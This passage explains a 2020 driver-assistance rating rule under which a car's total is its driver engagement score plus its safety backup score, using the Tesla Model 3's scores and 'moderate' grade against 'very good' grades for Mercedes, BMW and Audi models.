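In the first round, in 2020, the Tesla Model 3, for example, scored 87 for vehicle assistance, 95 for safety backup and 36 for driver engagement. Under this rule, its total was 36 plus 95, or 131, which earned a grade of "moderate", while the Mercedes GLE, BMW 3 Series and Audi Q8 earned "very good". A carmaker therefore cannot make up for a low driver engagement score with a higher vehicle assistance score.
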